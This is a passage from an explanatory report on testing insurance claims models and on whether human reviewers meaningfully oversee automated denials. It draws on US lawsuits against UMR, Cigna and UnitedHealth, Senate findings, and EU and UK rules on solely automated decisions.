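Each test claim also needs a label giving the right answer, and the easiest label to get is the insurer's original decision. Suppose the insurer's handlers correctly refused all 10,000 invalid claims in the example, but also refused 1,500 valid ones because they misread a policy term. A model trained on their decisions repeats those 1,500 wrong denials and adds 300 of its own. If testers use the handlers' decisions as the right answers, they will find only the 300 and conclude that one denial in 36 is wrong.

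A second model avoids the handlers' mistake but is otherwise identical. The test ranks the two models the wrong way round:

| | Agreement with past decisions | True accuracy | Wrong denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that repeats the handlers' mistake | 98.7% | 97.2% | 1,800 |
| Model that avoids it | 97.2% | 98.7% | 300 |

An insurer that chose the higher score would wrongly deny 1,500 more people. Correcting the labels with appeal results would help only a little, because most people don't appeal. The problem is harder in underwriting, because the insurer never learns what claims a refused applicant would have made.

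The IAIS paper and EIOPA's Opinion each include an annex that asks insurers to document how they built the "ground truth", the answers against which they judge a model, but they define the term differently. The IAIS defines it as "information that is known to be real or true" through direct observation rather than inference. EIOPA defines it as "real world data used to train and test the AI system". The IAIS definition is better for testing claims models. A file of old denials would meet EIOPA's definition, but it records what handlers concluded, which may not be what the policy covered.

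Better labels require people to re-examine old claims. The IAA suggests having several people label the same data independently, comparing their answers, and asking experts to review medical or legal material. For claims, the labelers should include some people who did not learn the job from the original handlers, and none of them should see the original decision. They should also examine some paid claims, because those contain mistakes too. This is expensive, and some disagreements will remain. If two experts disagree about 5% of claims, testers can't say with much confidence that a model is wrong about exactly 2%.

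### Unseen, later and unusual claims

A model can overfit, meaning it fits the quirks of its training claims so closely that it does badly on new ones. Developers therefore test it on claims kept out of training. In one method, k-fold cross-validation, they divide the data into k parts, train the model on all but one and test it on the part left out, then repeat this until every part has been used for testing.

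If the developers shuffle the claims before splitting them, each part contains both old and new claims. The test result is then weak evidence of how the model will perform next year, when repair prices have risen and customers drive different cars. To estimate future performance, the IAA suggests an out-of-time sample, made up of the most recent claims. These are the best guide to the near future, but their labels may be the least reliable because some customers are still appealing.

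Unseen claims can also accidentally contain the answer. If a file includes a note the handler wrote after refusing the claim, the model can use it to predict the refusal. The model will score very well in testing and then fail on new claims, which arrive without the note. Developers can also spoil a test by using it repeatedly. If they try 20 versions of a model on the same claims and keep the best, part of that version's score may be due to luck.

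Ordinary testing also reveals little about rare claims. If 100 of the 100,000 claims involve a vehicle adapted for a disability, a model could get every one of them wrong and lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. Testers have to look for such cases deliberately, and the IAIS recommends keeping a collection of them to reuse.

Testers can change one fact in an ordinary claim, such as the colour of the car, which could expose a problem with how the model handles dark paint before any customer loses money. They can also submit claims with a missing page or an impossible date to see what the model does when it should not guess. The IAA warns that some AI systems can give different answers to the same input, so testers should run the same claim several times to check that a customer's payment doesn't depend on chance.

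Testing should produce a set of limits on what the model may decide. The IAIS wants systems to fail safely or pass a case to a person when the case falls outside those limits. Testers will still miss some unusual cases because nobody thought of them.

### Comparing error rates between groups

A model with an acceptable overall error rate can still have a high error rate for some customers. Suppose that 10,000 of the 90,000 payable claims come from people over 75, and the model wrongly denies 600 of them, or 6%. It also wrongly denies 1,200 of the other 80,000, or 1.5%. The total is still 1,800, or 2%, but customers over 75 with valid claims are four times as likely to be refused as other customers.

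The choice of measure affects how serious this looks. The model pays 94% of older customers' valid claims and 98.5% of the others', a ratio of 0.95, which seems close to equal. But the odds that a valid claim is denied are about 4.2 times as high for older customers. In a 2024 letter on underwriting and pricing, summarised by the IAIS, New York's insurance supervisor encourages insurers to use several measures, including both of these. For claims, testers would do well to start with the share of valid claims that the model denies, because it shows how often the model harms customers.

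EIOPA warns that some fairness measures conflict with the actuarial principle that people with the same risk should pay the same price. For example, charging two groups the same average premium may be unfair in this sense if their risks differ. The AAE welcomes EIOPA's recognition of this conflict and supports documenting the trade-offs. But the conflict arises mainly in pricing and in deciding which applicants to accept. Once a policy covers a loss, the insurer owes the payment whatever group the customer belongs to, so actuarial fairness doesn't justify wrongly denying one group's claims more often.

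The IAA points out that an insurer needs to know people's protected characteristics to be confident that it hasn't discriminated. Leaving a characteristic such as ethnicity out of the model doesn't rule out discrimination, because other information, such as an address combined with an occupation, can act as a substitute for it. But insurers may have no record of some characteristics, including ethnicity, and the law may restrict collecting them. The IAIS suggests collecting this information where the law allows it, or using census figures for postcodes, which give only a rough indication because neighbours differ.

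### Running the model silently beside people

Before a model affects anyone, an insurer can run it on live claims while handlers decide them as usual, without seeing its answers. This tests the model with the photographs, forms and software it will work with in use.

The best evidence for this step comes from medicine, where researchers call it a silent trial. *The silent trial* describes a model for predicting obstructive hydronephrosis, a kidney condition, in infants. In earlier testing the model had an AUC of 0.90, meaning it would rank a randomly chosen infant with the condition above one without it 90% of the time. On live cases its AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. The researchers found that the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After they corrected these problems, the model's AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets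 of silent cases.

A claims model could easily run into similar problems. For example, a new version of an insurer's app might compress photographs differently and make small scratches harder to see. But we can't tell from one medical model how often insurance models fail in this way. A silent trial can also help an organisation choose thresholds and check that a system fits its working routine, according to *Artificial intelligence in context* (2025).

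Even in medicine, silent trials are not standardised. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 relevant studies among 891 articles. It found that researchers varied widely in how they described and justified their trials, and that there were no formal guidelines for conducting them.

When the model and a handler disagree, either could be wrong, so someone else should examine the claim without knowing who gave which answer. The trial also has to be large enough. Among 1,000 claims, the example model would make about 108 denials, 18 of them wrong, which is too few to compare age groups. A silent trial can't show whether handlers will begin to follow the model's recommendations once they see them.

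### Independent validators and a named owner

The developers' results then go to people who did not build the model. The IAA wants these validators to have suitable knowledge and training, but they need not be independent if that would be a burden disproportionate to the risk. Its checklist covers, for example, which acceptance criteria apply, how the developers dealt with known bias, and how they measured the uncertainty in the model's output.

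Validators should draw their own sample of claims and have someone examine it afresh, as well as reading the developers' report. If they accept the developers' test claims and labels, they can check every calculation and still miss the 1,500 wrong denials that the model copied from the handlers. They also need the authority to delay a launch, which is hard to exercise if they report to the manager who promised it for next month.

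The IAA recommends that the appropriate committee give final approval to a high-risk model after developers have resolved the problems validators found. In its documentation paper, the IAA also calls for sign-off before every deployment, update or fix. A committee can bring together people with different skills, but it can also leave nobody feeling responsible. The IAA therefore also wants each model to have an owner, who is accountable for its performance and decides when to retrain or retire it.

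The IAIS suggests charting who is responsible at each stage, since a data scientist may launch a model that the claims department later runs. The person who signs off on the model should see how many customers it affects, as well as percentages. It is harder to approve a model without thinking after reading "The model will wrongly deny about 1,800 of every 100,000 claims" than after reading "accuracy: 97.2%".

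A supervisor may later inspect the file, so it should allow someone else to repeat the tests. EIOPA expects records of the training and testing data and of the modelling methods, in proportion to the risk. Its illustrative annex adds the reasons for choosing the type of algorithm, the level of performance the insurer considers satisfactory, and the code. For high-impact uses, it also includes the training data and the random seeds, which are the starting numbers developers need to reproduce a calculation involving chance.

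### Monitoring for drift

The IAA distinguishes two kinds of drift that an insurer has to watch for after launch. In data drift, the incoming cases change, as when an insurer starts to attract many more young drivers. In concept drift, the right answer to the same case changes, for example because the insurer has rewritten a policy term. An insurer can notice new kinds of claim as soon as they arrive, but it needs recent claims with reliable answers to detect concept drift.

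A model's errors are harder to find once it is making the decisions. Suppose 1,800 of an insurer's 10,800 denials are wrong. If 5% of the people wrongly denied complain and win, the insurer will learn of 90 errors. It might conclude that fewer than 1% of its denials were wrong, when the true figure is nearly 17%. If skilled staff examined a random sample of 600 denials, they should find about 100 wrong ones.

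The IAA and IAIS recommend automatic alerts when a model's performance or incoming data changes significantly. An alert is useful only if someone must respond to it and has the authority to suspend the model. Insurers also need to be careful when retraining the model, because using its own decisions as training data would treat the 1,800 wrong denials as correct.

### Models bought from vendors

EIOPA and the IAIS both make clear that an insurer remains responsible for a model it buys. But the vendor may treat the code and training data as trade secrets and refuse to reveal them. EIOPA suggests contract clauses, external audits, and the insurer's own testing and monitoring. The IAIS lists possible contract terms, including information about the model's design and training data, regular independent audits, and a clear process for updates. The NAIC's 2023 model bulletin also suggests audit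 rights and terms requiring vendors to cooperate with regulators' inquiries, but only "where appropriate and available". A large vendor may not offer such terms to a small insurer.

The insurer can still test a model without seeing inside it by submitting its own claims, comparing the answers with carefully checked labels and filling in the same error table. It can't easily tell whether the vendor trained the model on some of those claims, which would make the model look more accurate than it is. The insurer should therefore include recent claims that the vendor has never received.

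Vendors' own evidence may not be a good substitute for an insurer's own tests. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* examined 36 commercial products that analyse eye images and found no published peer-reviewed evidence for seven of them. Of the 131 studies it found, only 38% were independent of the manufacturer, and 27% reported the version of the model. Even an independent study of a claims model would have limited value to an insurer whose policies and customers differ from those in the study.

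EIOPA and the IAIS allow insurers to use human oversight, among other measures, to compensate for a model that is hard to explain. The IAIS acknowledges that limited access to a vendor's model can make that oversight less effective. A handler who doesn't know what the model has overlooked will struggle to make up for it, so an insurer that can't examine a model has more reason to test its results thoroughly.

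The vendor may also change the model after the insurer has approved it. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 100,000 claims from 97.2% to 97.6%. The new version correctly denies 9,600 of the 10,000 invalid claims, up from 9,000, but it also wrongly denies 2,000 valid claims, up from 1,800. The vendor could honestly call this an improvement, even though 200 more customers would lose money they were owed.

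When a vendor updates a model, the insurer needs notice and enough time to run the old and new versions on a set of claims that it has kept from the vendor. It should compare the results claim by claim, because the new version may correct some old errors and make different ones, perhaps in a different group of customers. If the insurer reaches the model over the internet, the vendor may be able to replace it overnight, so the contract should let the insurer keep the old version until it has finished testing. Otherwise the insurer may first hear of the change from customers whose claims the new version has denied.

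## Cases in which insurers' human review was disputed

Insurers often answer doubts about a model by saying that a person makes the final decision or can correct it. Patients and the federal government have disputed what that person did in several American lawsuits over health cover. In one, nobody looked at a claim before the insurer denied it. In others, staff could see a computer's prediction, and the dispute is about how free they were to disagree with it.

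One case ended in a settlement. In the rest, the main rulings came on motions to dismiss, in which a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides whether the alleged conduct would break the law. A plaintiff who wins at this stage still has to prove the allegations.

| Case | What the system does | Type of system | What people do, according to the accusers |
|---|---|---|---|
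| UMR | Denies claims that are not on a list, or denies all claims of one kind | Fixed rule | Nothing until the patient appeals |
| Cigna's PxDx | Picks out treatments that don't match preset criteria | Fixed rule | A doctor signs denials in batches without opening files |
| UnitedHealth's and Humana's nH Predict | Predicts how much care a patient will need | Prediction from similar patients | Staff follow the prediction |

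### UMR: no reviewer until the appeal

UMR, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processes claims for employers that fund their own staff's health care. In its *Complaint* (2023), the US Department of Labor accused UMR of breaking the federal law on employee benefits in how it handled two kinds of claim.

The first was emergency care. For about 371 plans, UMR compared the diagnosis codes on each claim with a list. It treated the claim as payable if at least one code was on the list, and otherwise denied it without considering anything else. But the plans' own test was whether a sensible person with average medical knowledge could have thought the symptoms needed immediate attention. If a man goes to hospital with chest pain and turns out to have indigestion, the plan should probably pay, because his symptoms looked like an emergency even though his final diagnosis doesn't. UMR couldn't apply that test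 using a list of final diagnoses, however carefully it maintained the list. If UMR had validated its system by checking whether the system followed the list, it would have found no errors.

The second was urine drug screening, which the plans covered when medically necessary. According to the department, UMR denied every such claim from August 2015 to August 2018. It then began to allow some claims from emergency rooms and urgent care centres, because it had found that 98% of emergency-room denials were overturned on appeal. It continued to deny the others.

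Neither practice involved AI. People at UMR considered further information only when a patient appealed. Patients could appeal informally by telephone, but the department said UMR didn't tell them this.

A UnitedHealth representative told BNN Bloomberg in 2023 that the complaint dealt with practices "no longer in effect". In February 2025 UMR agreed to pay at least $20.25 million. The US Department of Labor's *Acting Secretary of Labor's Memorandum of Law* (2025) describes the terms. Patients would get $68.85 for each drug-screening claim, and up to $103.27 more if they sent further documents. UMR would reprocess emergency claims for the plans it still served, while patients in other plans could apply for up to $353.22 a claim. UMR also promised not to use either practice again unless the law changed to permit it. The court approved the deal by March 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *UnitedHealth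 Unit, DOL $20 Million Claim Denial Deal Gets Nod* (2025). UMR did not accept all of the department's allegations, and there was no trial to test them.

### Cigna's PxDx: a doctor who signs in batches

In March 2023 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that a system called PxDx let Cigna's doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Internal documents showed that the doctors had denied over 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

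The plaintiffs say PxDx finds treatments that don't match preset criteria. By this description, it is a fixed rule, not AI that learns from past cases. In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied even that PxDx is an "algorithm". It said it had used the process to help pay for high-volume, low-cost tests and treatments, and to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. Cigna had earlier called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

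Cigna's point about cost has some merit, since paying a doctor to review the file for a cheap test could cost more than the test. But it is a better argument for paying such claims automatically than for denying them automatically.

The legal dispute is mainly about who made the decision. Cigna's plans said that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its medical directors used the PxDx algorithm. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected that argument because the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge added that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request, as the plaintiffs alleged, could not even oversee the algorithm.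 The ruling left open the factual question of whether Cigna's doctors did no more than push the button.

Cigna also established, on the evidence before the court, that PxDx had not reviewed the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, for whom the case is named. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter, and that Cigna had sent no such letter about these claims. The plaintiffs had no evidence to the contrary. Their apparent mistake suggests how hard it is for a patient to find out who or what refused a payment.

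The judge also dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for the denied benefits themselves. According to the *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), three plaintiffs could still argue that Cigna had breached its duty to plan members, and two of them could also sue under California's unfair competition law. By August 2026, only two named plaintiffs remained, and Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. In the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed that the plaintiffs ask by October 29, 2026 to represent everyone affected and that Cigna reply by January 11, 2027, so the judge would not decide the request by December 2026. The earlier schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027.

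### UnitedHealth's nH Predict: a reviewer with a prediction

nH Predict is a product of naviHealth, a company that UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020. It concerns post-acute care, which patients receive after a hospital stay, often in a nursing facility. The tool compares a patient's diagnoses, age, living situation and physical function with those of similar patients.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient who entered a nursing facility in June 2019. A naviHealth document appeared to project that the patient would need 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth issued a denial on the 17th day. This match is weak evidence that naviHealth based the denial on the projection, because some patients really are ready to leave when naviHealth's prediction tool says they will be. The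 evidence would be much stronger if coverage ended on the predicted day for thousands of patients who had recovered at different speeds.

The family of Gene Lokken and others sued UnitedHealth in 2023, alleging that it had used the nH Predict tool instead of doctors to deny care. UnitedHealth says the claim rests on a "faulty premise" because it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed several claims but let the plaintiffs argue that UnitedHealth had broken its contracts. Its coverage documents said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

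UnitedHealth then asked to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the tool had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases. The court refused in September 2025 (Becker's, *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). In March 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota decided what UnitedHealth had to produce (*Order*, 2026).

| UnitedHealth must produce | UnitedHealth may withhold |
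|---|---|
| Policies and training materials for nursing-facility claims since January 2017 | Policies for facilities where it doesn't use nH Predict |
| Documents about the tool's design, goals and use, and the names of its developers | The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Documents about buying naviHealth to handle post-acute claims, and the savings it expected | Its overall value, revenue and profits |
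| Evaluation, pay and discipline documents for staff who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Documents from its AI Review Board and from government investigations into its use of AI in post-acute claims | Internal investigations into its use of other algorithms or AI tools |

These documents could show whether managers expected reviewers to follow the tool and what happened to those who didn't. The plaintiffs won't be able to use them to rerun the tool on old cases and measure its errors. In Law360's *3 Ways Policyholders Can Challenge AI Claims Handling*, lawyers at Cohen Ziffer advise policyholders suing over any kind of coverage to seek the insurer's AI training data. The Minnesota order suggests that a court may refuse such a request if the lawsuit is about a broken promise of human review rather than the model's accuracy.

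The court has deferred the main question of whether UnitedHealth used nH Predict to make coverage decisions. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence more than a year after the deadline, according to the *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026).

### The "90% error rate"

The often-cited 90% error rate for nH Predict is an allegation by plaintiffs, based on appealed cases. Nobody has measured how often the tool is wrong.

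In the Humana lawsuit over the same tool, the plaintiffs allege that patients win more than 90% of their appeals, whether internal or before federal administrative judges. They also say that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal, according to JD Supra. If both figures are right, then for every 100,000 denials, about 200 patients appeal and more than 180 win. These appeals are not enough to determine how many of the other 99,800 or so denials were wrong, and those denials probably include more weak cases. The share of all denials that were wrong could be far below 90% and still be unacceptable.

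An overturned denial counts as an error in the insurer's whole process, not necessarily in its tool. The tool may have predicted badly, a reviewer may have misused a reasonable prediction, or the patient may have sent new records with the appeal.

### Humana: paying for an individual assessment

Humana has had a contract with naviHealth since 2017. Customers allege that Humana let nH Predict decide when to stop paying for their care. McKnight's reported that Humana called the claims false and argued that patients had to use every stage of Medicare's appeals process before suing.

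In August 2025 the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky allowed the case to continue in part (*Memorandum Opinion & Order*, 2025). The surviving claims include breach of contract and fraud. The judge excused the patients from finishing the appeals process because they alleged that patients who won an appeal received another denial.

The judge also reasoned that the contract claim did not depend on any denial being wrong. The plaintiffs say they paid premiums for an individual assessment by medical professionals and got a cheaper service. If they are right, even customers who never made a claim could have lost money, and the proposed class includes them. This is a commercial argument that customers should get what they paid for, unlike Schwarcz's argument about respect. The plaintiffs may find it hard to show how much less the policy was worth without the promised review.

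### What Senate investigators found

The Senate subcommittee's majority staff examined more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of people in Medicare Advantage. They found that UnitedHealthcare had denied 8.7% of requests for post-acute care in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. For nursing facilities alone, the denial rate rose from 1.4% to 12.6%. The company's denial rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%.

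These figures cover prior authorization requests, whereas the nH Predict lawsuits mostly concern decisions to stop paying during a stay. The increase happened while UnitedHealthcare was introducing several kinds of automation, so the figures don't isolate the effect of any one tool. The company told Becker's Hospital Review that the report "mischaracterizes" its clinical practices and ignores federal criteria that require closer scrutiny of post-acute care.

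In 2021 UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. The company's internal committee minutes recorded faster handling and "an increase in adverse determination rate", which the committee attributed to evidence missed in the original reviews. The Senate staff noted that clinicians still made the denials, but made more of them when they used the technology.

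The company's explanation could be right, since a good tool should help reviewers find things they would otherwise overlook. But a tool that was better at finding reasons to refuse care than reasons to approve it would produce the same increase in denials. To tell which explanation is right, someone would have to re-examine a sample of the extra denials without knowing what the tool had suggested.

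CVS tested a model designed to "Maximize Approvals" and found that it approved more requests than the company wanted. CVS called an approval a "Mistake" if it thought it should have denied the request, and these were ten times as common for post-acute care as for acute hospital admissions. An insurer that counts only wrongful approvals as mistakes will tend to build a model that wrongly denies requests.

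The Humana findings show that an insurer can influence reviewers without a model. The staff could not determine how much Humana used automation to deny requests. But they found that its denial rate for long-term acute care hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after training sessions that stressed the cost of this care and suggested ways to explain denials to doctors.

### How review failed, or was said to fail

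UMR and Cigna both face accusations that nobody opened the individual file before denying a claim. A reviewer who doesn't open the file can't notice a mistyped code or a missing record. The same could happen in motor insurance, where a handler who approved a batch of 500 deductions for old scratches would not see that a concrete pillar had caused one of the scratches.

Other reviewers may open the file but have too little time to read it. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time", or a fifth of a second per claim, according to Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, a different tool, which pointed clinicians to evidence in the patient's records, cut six to ten minutes from each review. That could be an improvement if clinicians had spent those minutes searching for the right page rather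 than thinking about the patient.

Some reviewers may have time to disagree with an algorithm but be under pressure not to. The plaintiffs allege that Humana's employees could not depart from nH Predict, and that those who did faced discipline or dismissal. The Senate staff cite media reports that UnitedHealthcare set performance goals requiring reviewers to keep closely to an algorithm's recommendations. Such pressure differs from automation bias, in which people accept a machine's advice without enough checking, because a reviewer under pressure may know that the machine is wrong. If UnitedHealth pressured reviewers in this way, the evidence is most likely to be in the evaluation and discipline documents that the company must now produce.

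Patients could do little to correct a bad review if they didn't know the reasons for it. UMR told some emergency patients that their plan "excludes benefits for this treatment", although the Labor Department said the plans contained no such exclusion. The letters didn't mention the symptom-based test, so the man with chest pain would not have known to describe his symptoms. Humana customers say employees refused to give them their nH Predict reports.

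Patients who win an appeal may soon be denied care again. Sharon Merkley, one of the plaintiffs against Humana, says she received seven denials for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. She went back into hospital a month later and says Humana then denied her post-acute care five more times.

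## European and British tests of whether a person took the decision

The lawsuits over Cigna's and UnitedHealth's reviewers depended largely on what the insurers had promised their customers. In the European Union and the United Kingdom, data protection law gives people some protections regardless of a policy's wording. These protections apply to solely automated decisions, meaning those in which no person took a meaningful part. Regulators and courts have therefore had to work out when a person's part is meaningful.

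### Article 22 and the token reviewer

The main European rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It restricts solely automated decisions that have a legal effect on a person or affect them to a similar degree. According to *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026), cancelling a contract is a legal effect, and the regulation gives the refusal of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. Automatically cancelling an insurance policy therefore falls under Article 22, and automatically refusing to pay for an operation very probably does too. The driver who loses £180 over a scratched door is a harder case, because some customers would hardly notice the loss while others would struggle to buy food that month.

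Article 22 allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when a law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. If the decision uses health data, the insurer needs explicit consent or a legal basis in substantial public interest.

The EU's data protection authorities, then meeting as the Article 29 Working Party, adopted guidelines on the article in 2017. They read it as a prohibition, so it protects even people who have never heard of it. They also read "necessary" strictly, so a company that could reasonably decide in a less intrusive way can't rely on the contract. An insurer with 40,000 storm claims to settle in a week has a better argument that automation is necessary than one with a few dozen complicated claims.

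An insurer can avoid Article 22 by having a person take the decision, which creates a temptation to appoint someone who merely signs. The Working Party anticipated this in its guidelines. As the Dutch legal scholar Metikoš (2023) summarises them in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The reviewer should also consider all the relevant data.

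A call handler who can only read out the reasons for a denial lacks the authority to change it, and a motor claims handler asked to judge whether a patient needs surgery lacks the competence. Cigna's doctors presumably had both authority and competence, but if they spent 1.2 seconds on a claim, as the plaintiffs allege, they could not have considered the data.

The guidelines set no minimum review time or override rate. This is sensible, since a reviewer who agrees with every recommendation may be approving them without scrutiny or may be working with a very good model. It also means that an insurer can't use a single number to prove that its reviewers meet the standard.

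### SCHUFA and the bought-in score

Sometimes one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on this arrangement on 7 December 2023 in case C-634/21, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a probability and that the bank had made the decision.

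The Court gave "decision" in Article 22 a broad meaning, which could include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. SCHUFA's calculation was automated because it used profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The score itself also significantly affects the applicant, as Article 22 requires, if the bank "draws strongly" on it and almost always refuses applicants with poor scores. SCHUFA's score could therefore be a solely automated decision even though the bank sent the refusal.

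The Court was also concerned about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a "decision", the applicant could not get an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank probably could not explain a score it had not calculated.

Suppose a motor insurer buys a fraud score from a vendor and refuses 970 of the 1,000 claims that score above 80. On the Court's reasoning, the vendor may be making solely automated decisions about the claimants, even if a handler at the insurer signs each letter. The vendor would then need its own exception. It has no contract with the claimant, so it would have to argue that its score was necessary for the insurer's contract. That argument is difficult if the claimant is someone whose parked car the policyholder hit, because that person has no contract with either company.

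The comparison with SCHUFA has limits. SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, but if a vendor only follows an insurer's instructions, the insurer may be legally responsible for the whole process. A score that leads to a refusal resembles SCHUFA's, but one that leads to a phone call from an investigator may not affect the claimant enough.

The 97% figure also shows agreement, which is not quite the same as reliance. Handlers could have refused 970 claims because the score was high, which would be relying on the vendor, or because they investigated all 1,000 themselves and found forged invoices in 970. To show that its handlers investigated the claims themselves, an insurer will need evidence of what they did on each one.

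### What Uber could not prove

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered evidence of this kind in three linked judgments on 4 April 2023, in cases drivers brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one case, Uber had closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* describes Uber's defence that its software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Uber said its internal protocols required them to analyse other facts as well as the software's findings. As described, this process is more careful than having one handler check one recommendation.

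A lower court had accepted the defence, but the appeal court rejected it for three of the four drivers. It found that Uber had not shown that the reviews were "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation given by Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers. The risk team worked in Kraków, and the court saw no examples or figures for cases the team had decided on the basis of a conversation with the suspended driver, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

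The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed them before closing the account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention plausible.

An interview is imperfect evidence that a person took the decision, because an employee could study a driver's trips carefully without telephoning, or telephone after making up their mind. But Uber had to show that people influenced the result, and for the other three drivers it offered little evidence beyond a description of its procedure. An insurer in the same position would need more evidence than a manual that tells handlers to open the file.

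Ola's case is even closer to a reduced insurance claim, because its system deducted money from a driver's earnings. The lower court found in 2021 that the deductions were entirely automated. According to the UK Human Rights Blog (2021), the drivers' lawyer knew of no earlier ruling that workers were subject to automated decision-making under Article 22. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that the appeal court ordered Ola to disclose information about its use of earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores".

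Metikoš welcomes much of this but criticises the court for limiting the right to information about an algorithm's logic to fully automated decisions. A customer has just as much reason to want an explanation when a person takes the final decision but an algorithm does most of the assessment. Austria's data protection authority had taken a broader view of this right in 2020. Under the Amsterdam approach, an insurer that adds a competent reviewer improves the decision but may also have to tell the customer less.

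### The Dutch regulator's guidance and its fine

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority consulted on draft guidance about meaningful human intervention. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the draft calls for reviewers who have real authority to overrule an algorithm and who use that authority when a case warrants it. An insurer could therefore give every handler the power to reverse a denial and still fall short if handlers who see a clear mistake let it stand.

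In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000, about 1.85% of its worldwide turnover in 2025. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software had suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The French regulator, which worked on the case, refers in CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies that it ever automated permanent deactivations and says the fraud suspensions were usually brief, according to a news report carried by Euronext. It has appealed, and there was no final court decision by October 2026, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. (The EDPB, or European Data Protection Board, brings together the EU's data protection authorities.)

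Insurers have most reason to study the temporary suspensions in this case. If the fine survives the appeal, a company can break the law by automatically cutting off someone's money, even temporarily. An insurer that automatically stops a disabled worker's monthly benefit after a fraud flag is in a similar position. A two-day hold on a £390 car repair probably isn't serious enough to count.

### Germany's exception for insurance

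The GDPR lets countries authorise some solely automated decisions in their own laws, and Germany has done so for insurers. Section 37 of its Federal Data Protection Act allows such decisions about benefits under an insurance contract in two situations.

In the simpler case, the insurer grants the person's request in full. The German government's explanation of the bill gave the example of a motor insurer paying someone whose car one of its customers had damaged. The car's owner has no contract with that insurer, so the GDPR's contract exception would not clearly cover an automatic payment.

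The other situation arises mainly in private health insurance. An insurer may automatically apply binding fee rules for medical treatment, even if it pays less than the patient asked for. But it must let the patient obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. It must tell the patient about these rights no later than when it sends the decision. Section 37 also allows insurers to use health data in both situations, with suitable protection.

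If the driver with the scraped car lived in Germany, section 37 would let her insurer pay the whole claim without human involvement. It would not cover the reduced payment, because the system would have based that on an estimate of the scratch's age, which no binding fee rule can settle. The insurer could still try to rely on the GDPR's contract exception, but it would have to provide the required safeguards. Allianz's German pet insurance seems to fit section 37 well where it pays claims in full without human involvement.

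The German rule comes close to the division of work that Schwarcz favours, in which machines pay claims and people decide whether to refuse them. It is also easy to apply, since anyone can check whether the insurer paid the full amount requested, and there is no need to judge how hard a reviewer was thinking.

### Britain's new Articles 22A to 22D

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has replaced its Article 22 with four new articles. They apply only to decisions made on or after 5 February 2026. Emma Erskine-Fox of the law firm TLT describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards" (Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*).

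| Article | What it does |
|---|---|
| 22A | Defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", and defines which decisions are significant |
| 22B | Restricts decisions that use health data and other especially sensitive information |
| 22C | Requires safeguards, including information for the person, a chance to respond, human intervention and a way to contest the decision |
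| 22D | Lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement or a significant decision |

An insurer may now make most significant decisions automatically if it provides the safeguards. It no longer has to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, that a law authorised it or that the customer consented. This may make less difference to ordinary policyholders than to people without a contract, such as the owner of the parked car, because many insurers could already use the contract exception for policyholders.

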